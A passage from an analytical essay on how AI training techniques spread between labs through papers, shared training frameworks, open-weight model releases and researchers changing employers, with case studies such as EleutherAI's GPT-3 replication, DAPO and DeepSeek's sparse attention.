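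Cottier also predicted, only months before the GPT-4 report, that the three leading developers of language models (in his view Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would be more closed on average in every following year than they were then. He was 70% confident in this, and expected the wish to stay ahead and protect commercial secrets to outweigh the benefits of publishing. He was right about the direction, as GPT-4, o1 and the DeepMind rules show.

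The speed of the change would have been harder to predict from Cottier's evidence. Labs in his sample still almost always published their architecture and training settings, but OpenAI withheld both the next March. Either publishing helped with hiring less than Cottier thought, or a company as famous as OpenAI no longer needed that help.

He was also 70% confident that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and deliberately spread its capabilities. He suggested Meta, though he noted that it had taken about two years to match GPT-3. DeepSeek has fit the prediction better than Meta. It released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and its V4 report shows that it was still publishing in 2026, while Meta's transparency score halved in a year.

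Cottier thought it more likely than not that this openness would fade after five years, that is, after 2027. Either the leaders would be too far ahead for anyone to copy, or the open developers would decide their own models had become too dangerous to release.

### How long the secrets lasted

OpenAI's attempt to hold back GPT-2 worked for nine months at most. Before the staged release was over, students at two universities had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that others had released larger models since August.

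Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI released its GROVER model in stages, and Hugging Face kept some of its own models private. But Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, and motivated people could reproduce the full model. The episode is poor evidence of how long a lab can keep a technique secret, since OpenAI published this one on the first day.

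Reasoning models are a better test of whether secrecy holds back competitors. OpenAI announced the idea behind o1 but withheld the training method, and four months later DeepSeek published a working method with R1. DeepSeek's method may differ a good deal from OpenAI's, and outsiders can't check, but the difference hardly matters to a competitor as long as its own version works.

Outsiders were still guessing at GPT-4's size when other labs already had models as good, so keeping it secret did not preserve OpenAI's advantage. A capable lab may not need to know a rival model's size and architecture to match it.

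Cottier estimated that publishing GPT-3's training settings saved anyone who copied the model about 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. He also estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code too, EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time, would have finished its large model GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner. Meta, which had more experienced engineers, would have saved about two weeks on OPT-175B.

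One researcher's rough guesses suggest that withholding the details of a familiar kind of model delays another big company by weeks. The details of a newer method can be worth more. ByteDance's team had the GRPO algorithm and the same starting model as DeepSeek, but its first attempt scored 17 points lower than DeepSeek's.

The known cases may also understate how well secrecy works, because outsiders can only tell how long a secret lasted if it got out. If DeepMind blocked a paper in 2025 and no competitor has found the technique since, nothing in the public literature would show it, and DeepMind would have good reason not to mention it.

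## Open code and shared training frameworks

A paper can leave out details that a programmer has to settle before the code will run, such as default settings, data handling, fixes for numerical errors and how work is divided among chips. A lab that gets the code also gets these details, including those the inventors didn't think worth mentioning.

Implementation details sometimes account for most of an algorithm's benefit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, was supposed to beat an older method, TRPO, because of how it limits each update. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read OpenAI's standard code for PPO and found nine other changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code cuts off rewards outside a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. The team trained simulated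 robots to walk using all 16 combinations of four of these changes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They also added similar changes to TRPO. These changes affected the results more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did, so a programmer who worked only from the PPO paper would have missed most of the gain.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) tested many more such choices in over 250,000 experiments. The distribution of an agent's actions before training had a surprisingly large effect. Both studies used simulated control tasks, not language models, but the small adjustments in *DAPO* had a similarly large effect.

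Labs that train language models with reinforcement learning often use one program to write the attempts, such as the fast open-source vLLM, and another to update the weights. The two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when they hold the same weights. A fix called truncated importance sampling, which came from a blog post in August 2025, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. If vLLM gives a token 0.20 and the training program gives it 0.24, the multiplier is 0.24/0.20, or 1.2. According to Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, the training framework TRL now applies this fix by default whenever a user switches on vLLM, so the user doesn't have to know that the problem exists.

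### Release, reimplementation and framework

The inventors of a technique can release their own code. *DAPO* published its training code and prepared mathematics problems along with the algorithm, so anyone with enough chips could repeat the run.

If a lab releases no code, outsiders can write their own from the description of the technique, which is called reimplementation. They don't need permission, but they have to guess whatever the description omits.

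A shared framework, a training program that many groups use, saves even that work. Once someone adds a technique to it, everyone else can turn the technique on by changing a line in a settings file. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used DAPO this way, through verl, a framework that ByteDance maintains.

### EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but did not release the weights, dataset or training code. That July, Connor Leahy, who had reproduced GPT-2 as a student, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It was an online group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in public. VentureBeat reported that the group planned a model of 350 to 700 gigabytes, roughly the size of GPT-3.

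EleutherAI's volunteers had the settings in OpenAI's paper and free use of Google's TPU chips through a research programme. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised them NVIDIA chips as well. EleutherAI told its members that no money was involved. In return, the group would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights and try to make a smaller version that was easier to run.

Black, Biderman and colleagues did not have GPT-3's training text, so they spent months assembling the Pile, a collection of 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), they considered the data almost certainly the biggest known unknown in any comparison between their model and GPT-3.

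| Model | Weights | Share of GPT-3's size | Weights released | Training code and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Up to 1.5% | March 2021 | Mesh TensorFlow on TPUs |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 3.4% | June 2021 | Mesh Transformer JAX on TPUs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 11% | February 2022 | GPT-NeoX on 96 NVIDIA A100s |

OpenAI had not released its software for splitting a model among chips either, but NVIDIA and Microsoft had published substitutes, Megatron and DeepSpeed, and the GPT-NeoX code builds on both. Black and colleagues divided each layer between two chips and the stack of layers into four stages, so one copy of the model filled the eight chips of a single server. Twelve servers each trained a copy on different text and combined their updates. This layout kept the heaviest traffic inside each server, where connections are fastest.

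The group could not afford to tune a model this large by trial and error, so it took most settings from OpenAI's paper. That paper gives learning rates of 0.0001 for a model with 13 billion weights and 0.00006 for the full GPT-3, and Black and colleagues chose a value in between. They report it as 0.0000097, which is outside that range and is probably a typo for 0.000097. Anyone copying that number would train with steps ten times too small, but the group also released its training code, where readers can check the setting.

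Even the intended value was partly a guess, because the model was not an exact copy of GPT-3. GPT-3 alternates dense and sparse attention layers, while EleutherAI used only dense ones because they were simpler to program. EleutherAI also changed how the model represents a word's position, and ran two parts of each layer in parallel to save time. Black and colleagues thought their settings were almost certainly no longer the best.

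EleutherAI also had difficulties unrelated to OpenAI's secrets. It needed two weeks to get the network between its servers working. The training run then crashed more than once because people forgot to move saved copies of the model off a disk that was filling up. A programming oversight made each layer normalize its input in two separate ways instead of the single shared way the design called for. The team noticed too late to start again, though small tests later suggested that the mistake was harmless.

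Measuring the result was hard too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the usual method is to check which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. EleutherAI found that comparing the full text of the answers instead raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion. A lab that reads a rival's score without having the rival's test script could badly misjudge how far behind it is. EleutherAI had released its own script, the Evaluation Harness, which Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, counted among the group's resources that many other language-model teams were using.

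The volunteers never trained the full-size model. By mid-2021 their code could handle 175 billion weights, but chips were scarce worldwide. GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixth of what GPT-3 needed, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Relying on unpaid work also limited the project. Phang and colleagues describe members who lost interest, delivered late or never finished. After the February release many of the leaders left, Leahy to start a company called Conjecture and Gao to join OpenAI. EleutherAI struggled to keep people who were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

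EleutherAI also had less reason to keep trying to match GPT-3. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth among the largest freely available models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. The group turned to studying models, which had been its purpose all along. In 19 months it had built a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, and the lack of chips and paid staff had slowed it more than anything OpenAI kept private.

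### From paper to default setting

A framework leaves much less work to the user, as one of DAPO's adjustments shows. In code, the adjustment is a small change to how a program takes an average. GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt and then over the attempts. With one attempt of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, each token in the short attempt gets a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one gets 1/2,000. GRPO therefore punishes each token of a long, rambling wrong answer only lightly. DAPO gives all 1,100 tokens the same weight, 1/1,100.

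*DAPO* appeared online on March 18, 2025. Pan searched the complete change histories of seven reinforcement learning frameworks and found that one of them had added DAPO's new averaging 17 days after the paper appeared. TRL made it the default in August, so anyone who has run GRPO in TRL since then without changing that setting has used DAPO's averaging. DAPO's higher upper limit on each update spread even faster. The first framework added it after one day, and all seven now have it as an option, called `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. The team had built DAPO on verl, which probably helped.

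A later method, GSPO, limits how much an update can change the probability of a whole answer, while GRPO limits the change for each token. TRL added GSPO three days after the paper came out, and four other frameworks followed within a week.

Such speed is rare. Pan identified 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general method for training language models with reinforcement learning, and only 37 of the methods (2.3%) were added to any of the seven frameworks. Among methods that were added, the median delay was about 30 days. The number of papers per quarter rose from 72 to 386 over five quarters, while the number whose methods were added within 180 days stayed between five and seven.

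The maintainers rarely turned down methods in public. Of the 1,561 methods that no framework included, they declined or redirected proposals for just 12. Most of the 1,561 seem never to have been proposed, since 96% had no discussion thread that cited them.

Pan compared the included papers from 2025 with a random sample of the rest. Of the included papers, 41% had trained a model with at least 30 billion weights, compared with 10% of the others, and 29% changed only a number or weighting in an existing formula, compared with 9%. Releasing code made no visible difference, since 44% of each group had done so. These are only associations, and teams that can run large experiments differ from other teams in many ways. But the results fit the history of Muon, where labs cared most about evidence from large runs.

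Publishing a paper but withholding the code may not slow a technique's spread much, because other people can add it to shared frameworks. Pan counted 70 separate additions of methods that are now in at least three frameworks. The original papers' authors made 6, and named people who were not authors made 40. Most of the other 24 came from accounts that Pan could not identify.

A framework can include a method that nobody uses in a serious training run, so Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion weights. Pan found 8 of the 13 most widely included methods in those reports. A fair number of the methods are therefore used at scale, at least by companies that publish such reports.

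### Why companies give away their tools

One reason for companies to share their frameworks, as ByteDance did with verl and NVIDIA did with NeMo-RL, is that other people then do some of the maintenance. When an outsider adds a new method to verl, ByteDance can try it without assigning an engineer to write it. Pan's counts don't measure how much work this saves companies, because some of the non-authors counted may work for the company that runs the framework.

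Sharing probably also helps with hiring, since a recruit who has used verl at university can start work sooner. If a framework becomes the standard, researchers elsewhere will write their new techniques in it, so its owner can run them immediately. NVIDIA has the additional motive of selling chips.

Phang and colleagues report that outsiders could take ideas from EleutherAI's open discussions and publish them without credit. The group accepted this risk because it gained so much from people who dropped in with suggestions.

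For a company with secrets, the bigger drawback is that a shared framework records who changed what and when. Pan used these records to match changes with papers' authors, and a competitor could do the same. In five cases the code was public before the paper. REINFORCE++, another relative of PPO, was in a framework 55 days before its paper appeared. A lab can also reveal what it is working on without contributing a new method. If its engineers submit a fix for an error that occurs only in very large models of a certain design, competitors can guess what the lab is training. The lab could keep such fixes in a private copy, but then its engineers would have to reconcile that copy with every later improvement from outside.

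### NVIDIA and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, also runs the main website for sharing open models. On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, continue to support other companies' chips, and not require anyone to use NVIDIA's. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had refused a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

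The purchase still needed regulators' approval when NVIDIA announced it, so it has probably changed little yet. If it goes through, NVIDIA will control two of the seven frameworks in Pan's study. It could not take back the existing TRL code, which anyone may copy under its licence, but it could influence which defaults TRL adopts and which chips new techniques run well on first. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reported that commenters had a similar worry, that NVIDIA could arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own hardware. Huang's promises do not rule this out. Techniques would still reach everybody, but labs with other chips, including Chinese labs that use Huawei's, might have to do more of the adaptation themselves.

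### AI agents as reimplementers

AI agents, models that can write and run code on their own, could make reimplementing a technique much less work. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the task into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model graded the results. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Developers have since replaced the models in that test several times, so the 21% is a poor measure of what agents can do now.

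In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described porting 535,496 lines of Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript, to another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it benefits from such stories. Still, a port of that size would normally take a team of programmers many months.

Porting Bun was easier in one respect than reimplementing a technique from a paper. The agents had a complete, working original and a large set of tests, so they could check within minutes whether the new version behaved like the old one. Somebody who reimplements a rival's training method has no original to compare it with. A wrong average or a badly chosen limit makes the model somewhat worse without producing an error message, and finding the mistake may take an expensive training run. EleutherAI's normalization mistake went unnoticed for much of a run on 96 chips,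 although the code was public and the group had written it itself.

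## Open-weight models

A lab that releases a model's weights usually posts them on a site such as Hugging Face, with a configuration file, code for running the model and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Many labs also publish a technical report.

### What the files show

The weights are a set of named matrices. Their names and dimensions, together with the configuration file, show how many layers the model has, how wide they are, which kind of attention it uses and how many bits each weight takes. The developer can't leave any of this out, because nobody could run the model without it.

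Outsiders can also check what the developer tells them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), over 90% of the model's weights are stored at 4.25 bits each. These 114.7 billion weights take up about 61 billion bytes. If the other 2.1 billion weights are stored at 16 bits each, they add about 4 billion bytes, and the total of 65 billion matches the size of the model file.

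The released files show almost nothing about how the developer arrived at the model. Matrices of the same dimensions could come from any mixture of training text, and they don't record the learning rate or the order of the training data. A developer that tried ten kinds of attention releases only the one it chose, so its rivals can't tell from the files which nine worked less well.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI had withheld even the size of GPT-4, but it disclosed most of the architecture of gpt-oss-120b. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token.

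| Part of the model | OpenAI's choice |
|---|---|
| Size | 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, of which each token uses 5.1 billion |
| Experts | 128 per layer, 4 for each token |
| Attention | Layers alternate between looking back 128 tokens and looking at the whole text |
| Attention heads | 64, sharing 8 sets of stored keys and values |
| Ignoring text | A learned number in each head that lets it pay attention to nothing |
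| Text length | Up to 131,072 tokens, through a public method called YaRN |
| Tokenizer | 201,088 tokens, extending the set that GPT-4o uses |
| Number format | 4.25 bits per weight in the experts, already in use during post-training |
| Reasoning effort | Three levels, which the user sets with a keyword |
| Training compute | 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips |

Most of these techniques were already public, and the alternating attention goes back to GPT-3. But rivals learned which of them OpenAI had chosen for a model that performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models. They could also see a few oddities, such as a non-standard version of a common activation function.

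OpenAI was much vaguer about training. It described the data as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and said the reinforcement learning was similar to what it used for its closed model o3. It didn't disclose the algorithm or settings. But it let users see the full reasoning traces, which it had hidden from o1's customers. Outsiders still don't know how much of the architecture OpenAI's closed models share.

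### From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has become a template for other labs. Its two main architectural techniques are a mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits both to earlier DeepSeek work and describes them as thoroughly validated in V2, released in May 2024.

A model writing text stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this store becomes a bottleneck with long texts. Latent attention saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token in place of the keys and values, and expanding it when needed.

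Latent attention stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for a common alternative in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, a text of 131,072 tokens needs 9 gigabytes with latent attention and 33 with the alternative.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, seven months after V3. It kept V3's 61 layers, its latent attention and its 8 active experts per token. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, wrote on the Chinese site Zhihu that the company had tested many other architectures before training K2, and that none had beaten V3's. K2 already combined a new optimizer with a larger size, and Moonshot did not want a third untested change. He listed four differences between the two models' configuration files:

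| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | Better predictions for the same computation per token |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | Much cheaper on long texts |
| Layers without experts | First 3 | First 1 | Only the first layer spread work unevenly among its experts |
| Experts sorted into groups | Yes | No | Grouping doesn't help when each chip holds about one expert |

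*Kimi K2* gives the measurements behind the first two changes. In small tests, using 8 of 384 experts reached the same loss with about 13% less computation than using 8 of 256. Going from 64 heads to 128 improved the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2%, but raised the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%. Moonshot took a proven design from DeepSeek and used its own experiments to improve the settings.

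Latent attention has also spread outside China. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* has dated fact sheets on open models, and by March 2026 these included models with latent attention from Mistral in France and Sarvam in India.

### Sparse attention

DeepSeek's next architectural change spread faster. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which becomes very expensive in long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention first uses a small, cheap network, the indexer, to decide which earlier tokens are worth attending to. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the indexer's score for an earlier token s, seen from the current token t, as:

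score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

Each of the indexer's heads compares a vector from the current token with one from an earlier token and ignores the result if it is negative. The weighted sum of the results is the earlier token's score. The model applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or one in 64 if the text has 131,072 tokens. The total saving is less than 64-fold because the indexer still has to score every token. Zhipu estimates that the method cuts attention computation in long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

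DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, at the end of September 2025, and published the full V3.2 report in December. Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses it, on February 11, 2026. The lag was therefore four and a half months from the first release, or about ten weeks from the full report. Raschka lists several later adopters:

| Date (2026) | Model | Use of DeepSeek's sparse attention |
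|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu's GLM-5 | In every layer |
| June | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Each selection of tokens also serves the next three layers |
| August | A 770-billion-weight model from Tencent | In every layer, with selections shared between layers |
| October | A trillion-weight model from Mistral | A modified version, with selections and stored keys and values shared between layers |
| November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | In 24 of 93 layers |
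| November | Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash | In 6 of 43 layers |

Moonshot adopted the method more than six months after DeepSeek had replaced it in its flagship models. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April, use a newer kind of attention that also compresses the stored text.

Labs borrow from one another in several directions. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a Zhipu model from August 2026 that combines two DeepSeek techniques, one of them sparse attention, with Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. The model appeared only 30 days after Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Moonshot had already released a smaller model with the same kind of attention in 2025. Raschka also finds in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3's experts have essentially the same design as those in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Similar designs don't prove borrowing, since two labs can have the same idea, but Zhipu clearly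 borrowed from DeepSeek, because its report names DeepSeek as the source.

### What Zhipu had to change

Zhipu had to adapt DeepSeek's latent attention for models trained with Muon. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report, a model with latent attention scored 33.5 on a coding test, while one whose heads shared keys and values scored 38.5. Muon had been updating whole matrices that contained the weights of many heads. Zhipu split these matrices up and applied Muon to each head separately, which raised the score to 36.7. The split also kept attention scores stable, so Zhipu did not need the clipping that Moonshot had invented for Kimi K2.

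DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads to suit NVIDIA's H800 chip. Zhipu, which also wanted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. This left the computation needed for training unchanged but reduced the computation needed to run the model.

Zhipu also improved a third DeepSeek technique, multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. DeepSeek trained this module for one drafting step but used it for more. Zhipu trained it for three drafting steps, using the same weights for each. On Zhipu's own test prompts, the main model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

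### Why the report often matters more

Zhipu could have run sparse attention with only the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2, but it would have had to work out how to train it. DeepSeek's method starts from a finished model with ordinary attention. The developer first trains the indexer with the rest of the model frozen, then trains both together on the tokens the indexer selects. DeepSeek also published code to leave no doubt about the details.

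Zhipu followed the same two stages but used only 20 billion tokens in the second, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. GLM-5 then did about as well on long texts as it had with full attention, better on two of four tests and worse on one. The next lab to adopt sparse attention can therefore start with about 2% as many tokens as DeepSeek used in the second stage, and it could not have learned this from either model's weights.

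Zhipu's report also includes experiments that failed. In a model with 9 billion weights, Zhipu limited every second layer to the last 4,096 tokens. The model's score on a test of finding information in long texts fell from 75 to 45, even after retraining on 190 billion tokens. A more careful choice of layers brought the score up to 70. In a separate test on a different model, sparse attention lost only 0.35 points. Zhipu calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", which is too strong for a method that ignores most of the text at each step. Another lab would still save a lot of computing time by knowing which alternatives did worse.

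Weights are more useful for research when a lab releases models from before and after a change. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp differs in architecture from V3.1-Terminus only in its sparse attention. *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) could therefore use the pair to test a rival method against both full attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention. It could not make the same comparison with GLM-5.2, because Zhipu has not released a full-attention version of that model.

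Outsiders can also improve a technique without training a large model. *SparDA* (2026) freezes the weights of GLM-5.1 and trains a small addition that predicts which tokens the next layer will need. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports text generation up to 14.5% faster than with IndexCache, the method of sharing selections that Zhipu built into GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Zhipu can use these improvements too, so they get some research in return for their releases.

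### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that sells access to a model through an API can block a customer or withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it could do neither with gpt-oss, and that attackers could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Before the release, it trained such versions itself with its own training tools, and concluded that even these did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability or for cyber capability. It can't reverse the release if somebody later finds a better way to retrain the model.

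People soon copy and modify open-weight models. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, had a version of Kimi K3 with shorter reasoning within two months of K3's release. Nous Research has retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Raschka also lists an adapter for another Qwen model, a 934-megabyte file that changes how a model with 27 billion weights behaves. On Hugging Face, the user vcruz305 offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash as *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, in a format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. People could still download this copy if Zhipu deleted its own files.

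The best-known case of a limited release becoming an open one is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the models' weights, 65 billion of them in the largest model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but too many people already had them to stop them spreading. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a laptop. That July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone, including most businesses.

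Earlier releases also make later ones easier to justify. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests existing ones came close to a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately made harmful. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but each stronger model permanently raises the standard of comparison for the next developer.

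### Techniques or capabilities?

Most people who download a model want its capabilities. Fireworks and Nous Research got strong models without paying for pretraining. The main limit is memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, while gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

Architecture is the technique outsiders can read most easily from a model's files, but it may be one of the less important ones. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes how similar models such as DeepSeek-V3 still are to GPT-2 and asks whether developers have mostly been polishing the same design. Training data, which the files don't reveal, probably accounts for more of the difference between models.

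Zhipu and Moonshot used DeepSeek's designs but trained their own models. The clearest example of borrowing a technique without the finished capability is a German-English model from July 2026. Its developers used the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but trained the model from scratch on 26.7 trillion tokens.

Buck and Anders, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argue in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that open-weight models have taught outsiders about many aspects of training, including reinforcement learning. This is true of the releases as a whole, but outsiders learned about GRPO and the training method for sparse attention from the papers, not the weights.

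Open weights therefore mainly spread capabilities, except among the few labs that can afford to train a large model. Those labs get techniques from the reports and code, and could have used most of them even if DeepSeek had kept its weights private. The weights added proof of V3's quality, since Moonshot could run the model itself instead of relying on DeepSeek's claims.

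## Researchers who change employers

Zhipu could adopt DeepSeek's sparse attention because DeepSeek had explained how to train it. When a lab doesn't publish a method, a rival can still hire someone who has used it. The recruit can bring ideas, settings and the tacit knowledge that papers omit.

### What a researcher may take along

A researcher who leaves a lab may take her general skill and judgment, such as a feel for when a training run is about to go wrong. She may not take files or disclose trade secrets, even from memory. American law defines a trade secret broadly, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Many unpublished training methods probably qualify.

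In practice it is hard to tell a secret from good judgment. Suppose an engineer had left ByteDance just before the *DAPO* paper came out, knowing that raising the upper limit on each update helps. At her new lab she might only remark that the usual limit looks tight, and her colleagues could then find a good value with a few experiments. A court would struggle to decide whether she had given away a secret, and ByteDance would probably never hear of the remark. Copying files would be riskier for her, because it often leaves a record on the employer's computers.

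Knowledge of what failed is even harder to police. Moonshot tested many architectures before it settled on DeepSeek-V3's. Someone who had seen the results could save a new employer months of work by not proposing the rejected ones. Negative results that were expensive to obtain can count as trade secrets too, but the old employer would have to prove why a rival did not run an experiment.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that the law is only a partial barrier to the spread of information between employers, given the "enormous difficulties in defining in any sharp way an item of information" (quoted in *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal, 2010). Employers usually add a confidentiality agreement, but breaches are difficult to detect or prove, as Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) note in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*.

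### Evidence from patents

Most of the evidence on hiring and know-how comes from patents, because a patent lists its inventors, usually their employer, and the earlier patents it builds on. For *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) looked for semiconductor engineers who had patented first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after discarding the doubtful ones. After moving, these engineers filed 82 patents, which cited 572 earlier patents.

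For each cited patent, the team picked a control, an uncited patent of the same technical class and nearly the same date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old American employer significantly more often than the controls did. They did not come from the engineer's old region significantly more often. The recruits therefore seem to have brought knowledge of their old employer's work more than general knowledge of what people in the region were doing.

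Samsung is the best example of a company that acquired know-how by hiring engineers from other firms. It entered the memory-chip business in 1983 and tried to license designs from the leading American and Japanese makers, but they all refused. Micron, a start-up short of money, agreed but was reluctant to share its know-how. Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with engineers, many of them ethnic Koreans, from IBM, Intel and other American companies. Some Korean companies paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their chief executives.

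Within six months of announcing its entry, Samsung had mastered the design and production of 64K chips, which competitors had expected to take three years. Ten months later, the Silicon Valley laboratory had its own design for the next generation, 256K, which was better than the one Samsung had licensed. By 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked overseas. The licence alone would not have been enough for this progress, but recruits were not the only other reason for it. Samsung also spent heavily on research and got a lot of help from equipment makers.

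Hiring does not always transfer knowledge this well. *Learning-by-Hiring*, a companion paper by Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), used regressions on the patents of engineers who moved from American to foreign companies. Knowledge was more likely to pass when the engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, the engineer worked outside the employer's core business, and the employer was less tied to its own past research. If AI labs are similar, a lab that has never trained a reasoning model would learn more from its first recruit in that field than a leading lab would from its fiftieth.

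Studies like these can exaggerate the effect of hiring, since companies tend to recruit people whose work already interests them. Singh and Agrawal found that hiring companies were citing the recruits' patents unusually often even before the move. To allow for this, they compared the rise in citations of a recruit's earlier patents after the move with the change for similar patents. Citations of the recruits' earlier patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 per patent per year. After the adjustment, they estimated that hiring an inventor roughly triples a company's use of her earlier ideas, an increase of about 202%. They admit that even this comparison does not fully establish cause and effect.

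Recruits accounted for almost half of the increase by building on their own earlier inventions, while inventors who had not collaborated with them accounted for only a third. The recruit's share stayed high for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues picked up her knowledge. A company that hires someone for an idea may therefore depend on that person to use it, and she can demand much of what the idea is worth. This dependence is probably weaker in AI, because a recruit can add a technique to the lab's shared training code, and everyone there can still use it after she leaves.

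Former colleagues also keep talking, and the company that lost the employee can learn from the new employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot* reports that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their employees.

Patent citations reveal little about the unpublished settings and failed experiments that a frontier lab would most like to keep secret. An inventor has to publish a technique to patent it, so citations mostly track ideas that a rival could have read about anyway.

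### Who hires whom in AI

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) counts AI workers' moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It starts from about 535 million employment records and classes a job as AI-related if its title or description contains any of 213 terms.

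AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the top tenth of recruiting companies went from hiring 56% of the AI workers who moved to hiring 73%. Companies that had hired more AI workers in the past also attracted slightly more than a proportional share of new ones. In the United States, new AI hires grew with past hires to the power of 1.046, so a company with twice the past hires could expect 2.06 times as many new ones. For other workers the exponent was 0.965, which gives 1.95 times as many.

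The group of most central companies also changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it recruits from other high-scoring companies. About 73% of American companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 91% in the network of non-AI workers.

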